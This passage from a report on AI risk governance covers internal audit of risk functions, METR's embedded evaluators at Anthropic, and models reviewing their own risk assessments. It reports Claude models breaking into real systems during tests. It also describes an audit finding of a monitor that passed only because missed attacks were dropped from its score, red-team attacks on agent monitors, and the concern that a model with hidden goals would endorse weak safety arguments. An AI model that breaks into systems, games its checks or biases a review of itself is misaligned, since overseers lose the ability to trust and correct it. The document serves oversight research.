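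Fear of dismissal can keep employees from raising safety concerns before a decision is made. OpenAI's directors heard about the test in India because an employee was willing to approach one of them. If that employee had just seen the company dismiss three colleagues after an investigation into their private messages, they might have said nothing. The risk function would then have lost a source of information, even though its formal powers had not changed.

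Finally, some risk functions have no clear authority over the stages at which most of the 2026 stops took place. The SSC has explicit power to halt a release, but that would not have covered OpenAI's two pauses, which concerned training, evaluation and research use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. The wait would give a risk function time to object to internal use, but only if someone outside research can extend it.

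### What the public does not see

If a head of risk persuades a research team to drop a dangerous experiment, there is usually no cancelled launch or anything else for a journalist to report. The public is more likely to learn of a refusal that management ignores, because someone angry may leak it or an incident may follow.

This can badly distort the record. Suppose a risk function objects to 25 decisions, and management accepts 20 of the objections and overrules 5. If outsiders learn of only 2 of the accepted objections but 4 of the overruled ones, the function will appear to win a third of its disputes when it actually wins 80%.

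The public record can also make risk functions look stronger than they are. Companies have reasons to publicize their pauses, especially while they ask governments for industry-wide rules and prepare to sell shares. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. When staff are afraid to object, managers have no objection to override, so there is no override for anyone to leak. It is therefore hard to know whether the public cases overstate or understate the strength of risk functions.

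The record is also a poor guide to who made a decision. A company would probably announce a stop in its own name even if a risk officer had forced it on a reluctant chief executive. No risk function is known to have imposed any of the 2026 pauses, but this is therefore only modest evidence that none did. The two delays that the SSC formally requested became public only because its chair testified in a lawsuit.

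Companies could publish more without revealing secrets. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has given no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outsiders would learn much more from a yearly count of objections, delays and overrides, broken down by training, internal use and release, than from another announced pause. The most informative number would be how often the risk function prevailed over the chief executive.

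## Who checks the risk function?

A yearly count of objections and overrides would be of little use if the risk function compiled it and nobody else checked it. A head of risk may be as reluctant as a research lead to admit a mistake. A board may also struggle to tell whether a risk function has stopped objecting or has nothing to object to. Checking the risk function is a job for internal audit, but most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not provide for an internal audit function. Outside evaluators do some of this work instead, most visibly at Anthropic.

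### Setting up an internal audit

In the design Gomez and colleagues describe, a chief audit executive runs the function and reports directly to the board. The executive ranks the company's activities by risk and proposes an audit plan, usually for the next twelve months, for the board to approve. If management approved the plan instead, managers could leave out the launch process in the year when it was weakest.

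An audit can cover the model, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it.

| Subject | A typical question | How long the findings stay useful | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests reflect what the model can really do? | Briefly, because models and attacks change fast | High |
| Systems | Do the monitors raise alerts that someone acts on? | Longer | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right person approve the launch, with the right information? | Longest | Low |

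Governance audits are cheap because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but on their own they can mislead. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers then exploited. In a comparable case, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An auditor who sent forbidden test requests through every route to the model each quarter should have found such a gap within about three months.

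The company can employ the auditors, hire a firm, or do both. Its own auditors know the systems and can read secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, though it knows less about the company and may want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. That seems right for a frontier developer, as long as auditors recruited from the research or safety teams wait before auditing anything they helped to build.

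Auditors need incident records, interviews with staff, test logs and sometimes code, as well as policies and organisation charts. The company can limit the risk of leaks by giving different auditors different levels of access, or by ending access when the audit finishes.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest a narrower review, taking six to eight weeks, for surprises such as a launch without the required sign-off.

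### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions last year, counting updates, and its auditors examine ten. They should choose the ten from a list drawn up from the servers that run the models, because the risk function's files may omit releases that the function never reviewed. For example, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India would not have appeared among the Deployment Safety Board's approvals.

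If four of the 40 releases lacked a required approval, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. If only one release lacked approval, the chance would be 25%. The auditors therefore use software to check all 40 for a signed approval, and do the slower checks only on the sample.

For each of the ten releases, they compare the approved evaluation plan with the test logs. They check which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts it got, how the testers scored cheating, and whether anyone changed the plan after the first results. The logs have to come from storage that neither the research team nor its AI agents can alter. In this invented case, eight releases match their plans. In the ninth, the plan called for ten attempts at each task, but the testers ran three. In the tenth, the testers used a version from two weeks before the end of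 training.

Next, the auditors trace every limit exception back to its approver. Five of the releases relied on an exception, and the auditors find no problem with three of the exceptions. A deputy from the research team approved the fourth because the head of risk was on leave. The fifth expired on 3 June, but staff kept using the model until 24 June.

The auditors then look for breaches that have no exception in the register. They find a monitor that passed its test only because someone had dropped some missed attacks from the score.

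The report to the board's audit committee lists these five gaps, with the rule each one broke, its likely cause, who will fix it and by when. The head of risk can reply in writing but cannot edit the findings. At least two of the gaps are the risk function's fault, because it had not named an independent deputy and nobody was tracking the expiry dates. The auditors have shown that the board relied on two sets of test scores that did not mean what directors thought, and they can ask for new tests. They have not judged whether any of the ten models was safe.

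### Anthropic's outside evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

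Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. The table also lists two reviews that Anthropic's policy provides for.

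| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | METR's donors | Its findings, apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not reported | What Anthropic approves |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Not reported | Less than METR |
| External reviewer of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Not specified | Everything except confidential information |
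| Yearly reviewer of procedure | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Not specified |

None of them is known to have the power to block a launch. Even the formal external review of a Risk Report starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier, before the board and the trust see the report.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

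NDTV reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it does not depend financially on Anthropic's goodwill, but it needs access from Anthropic to do this work.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends on foundations financed partly by Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the claim, and Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Anthropic's minimum rules for external reviewers bar the reviewing organisation, and the people conducting or supervising the review, from having a financial interest in the company, but do not mention donors. Publishing the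 names of METR's large donors who hold shares in AI developers would let readers judge whether there is a conflict of interest.

### What METR has disagreed with

METR's published reviews mostly accept Anthropic's conclusions but criticise how the company reached them. The clearest case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

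METR found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave a more worrying answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but the selective follow-up could only make the result less worrying.

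METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use, and would probably have rejected the conclusion without it.

METR's review had some effect on Anthropic's report, though the model stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR criticized this in a draft, then dropped the criticism from its final version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

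In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

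Anthropic had the right to veto or redact both reviews but did neither. For the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR had much more access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The public therefore had to rely more on METR's word.

METR also tests safeguards directly. In the spring of 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in the autumn a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This may be the most useful kind of outside review for a head of risk, because a flaw in a monitor is hard to dispute and someone can fix it.

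### A review of procedure only

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review is supposed to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The February report could have passed such a review with the 16-person survey as its main evidence, as long as it had gone through the required steps.

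Checking whether a developer followed its procedures is still useful. Anthropic's own 2024 review found that some tests were late and some techniques were missing, and an outsider might have found more. But Anthropic does not commit to publishing the yearly review or to letting the reviewer report directly to the board. The internal auditor that Gomez and colleagues propose would report directly to the board and could also assess whether the evaluations were sound.

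### When the reviewer is the model

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a chapter on misaligned behaviour, which argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The chapter includes a section of about two pages, headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", for which Anthropic had one of those models, or a closely related one, comment on the argument.

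The obvious objection is that Claude is reviewing itself. If it had hidden goals, it would have a reason to approve a weak argument for its own safety. Even an honest model could share the blind spots of the models it was judging, because their training was similar. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

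A model's criticism is still useful because people can check it. If Claude points out that a conclusion on page 60 contradicts a figure on page 30, readers can compare the two without having to trust Claude. Its approval is much less useful. A developer could test how far to trust that approval by planting errors in a draft, half of which make the model being assessed look safer than it is and half more dangerous. A reviewer that caught nine in ten of the errors that overstate the danger, but only four in ten of those that understate it, would appear biased in the model's favour. Using another developer's model as a second reviewer would also help, though the two might share some faults.

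Ruling out all review by AI is hardly practical. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 working years to review them.

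The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is mildly reassuring, but a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Planting a few hundred fake incidents would give a much better estimate of the share it misses.

### Can any reviewer keep up?

METR published its May review 63 days after its work officially began, and its October review 67 days after Anthropic published the report. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in 67 days as it used to make in about four and a half months. Even a six-week rapid audit would take more than a third of the roughly 110 days between major models.

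Closer access helps outside reviewers, and in one case outsiders with good data judged whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold about as quickly as the company did. METR collected its evidence on the speed-up until 29 October and published a week later. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the result and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

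Reviewers will find it harder to follow research when AI agents design and run thousands of experiments. They could focus on what changes more slowly, such as who can grant an agent access to a sensitive system and whether the logs are complete. Software could check each release for an approval as it happens. But a reviewer who cannot delay anything can only comment on what has already happened, so a developer that wants an independent judgement before it acts will sometimes have to wait for one.

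### Could outsiders replace an internal function?

The first argument for relying on outsiders is that the chief executive cannot fire them or decide their bonuses. METR's staff can publish a disagreement that a head of risk could only take to the board. They can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information. A small developer might learn more from a few weeks with such a team than from a risk unit of two people who own shares in the company.

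One objection is that six outside evaluators at a company of about 5,300 people cannot attend every planning meeting or approve every test plan. They also depend on insiders for evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risks relied mainly on the company's answers about a list of assumptions, and that METR did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. And outside evaluators need staff who feel free to talk to them, which OpenAI may have discouraged by dismissing its main contact with METR.

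The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins supports both sides. The company's first search missed it, and staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Without an outside reviewer to prepare for, the incident might have stayed hidden. But Anthropic's own staff had the records and recognised that the search had missed some of them.

A developer could give its embedded evaluators more authority, including a veto over launches. They would then be doing the risk function's job and would have their own past decisions to defend when something went wrong, so someone else would have to audit them.
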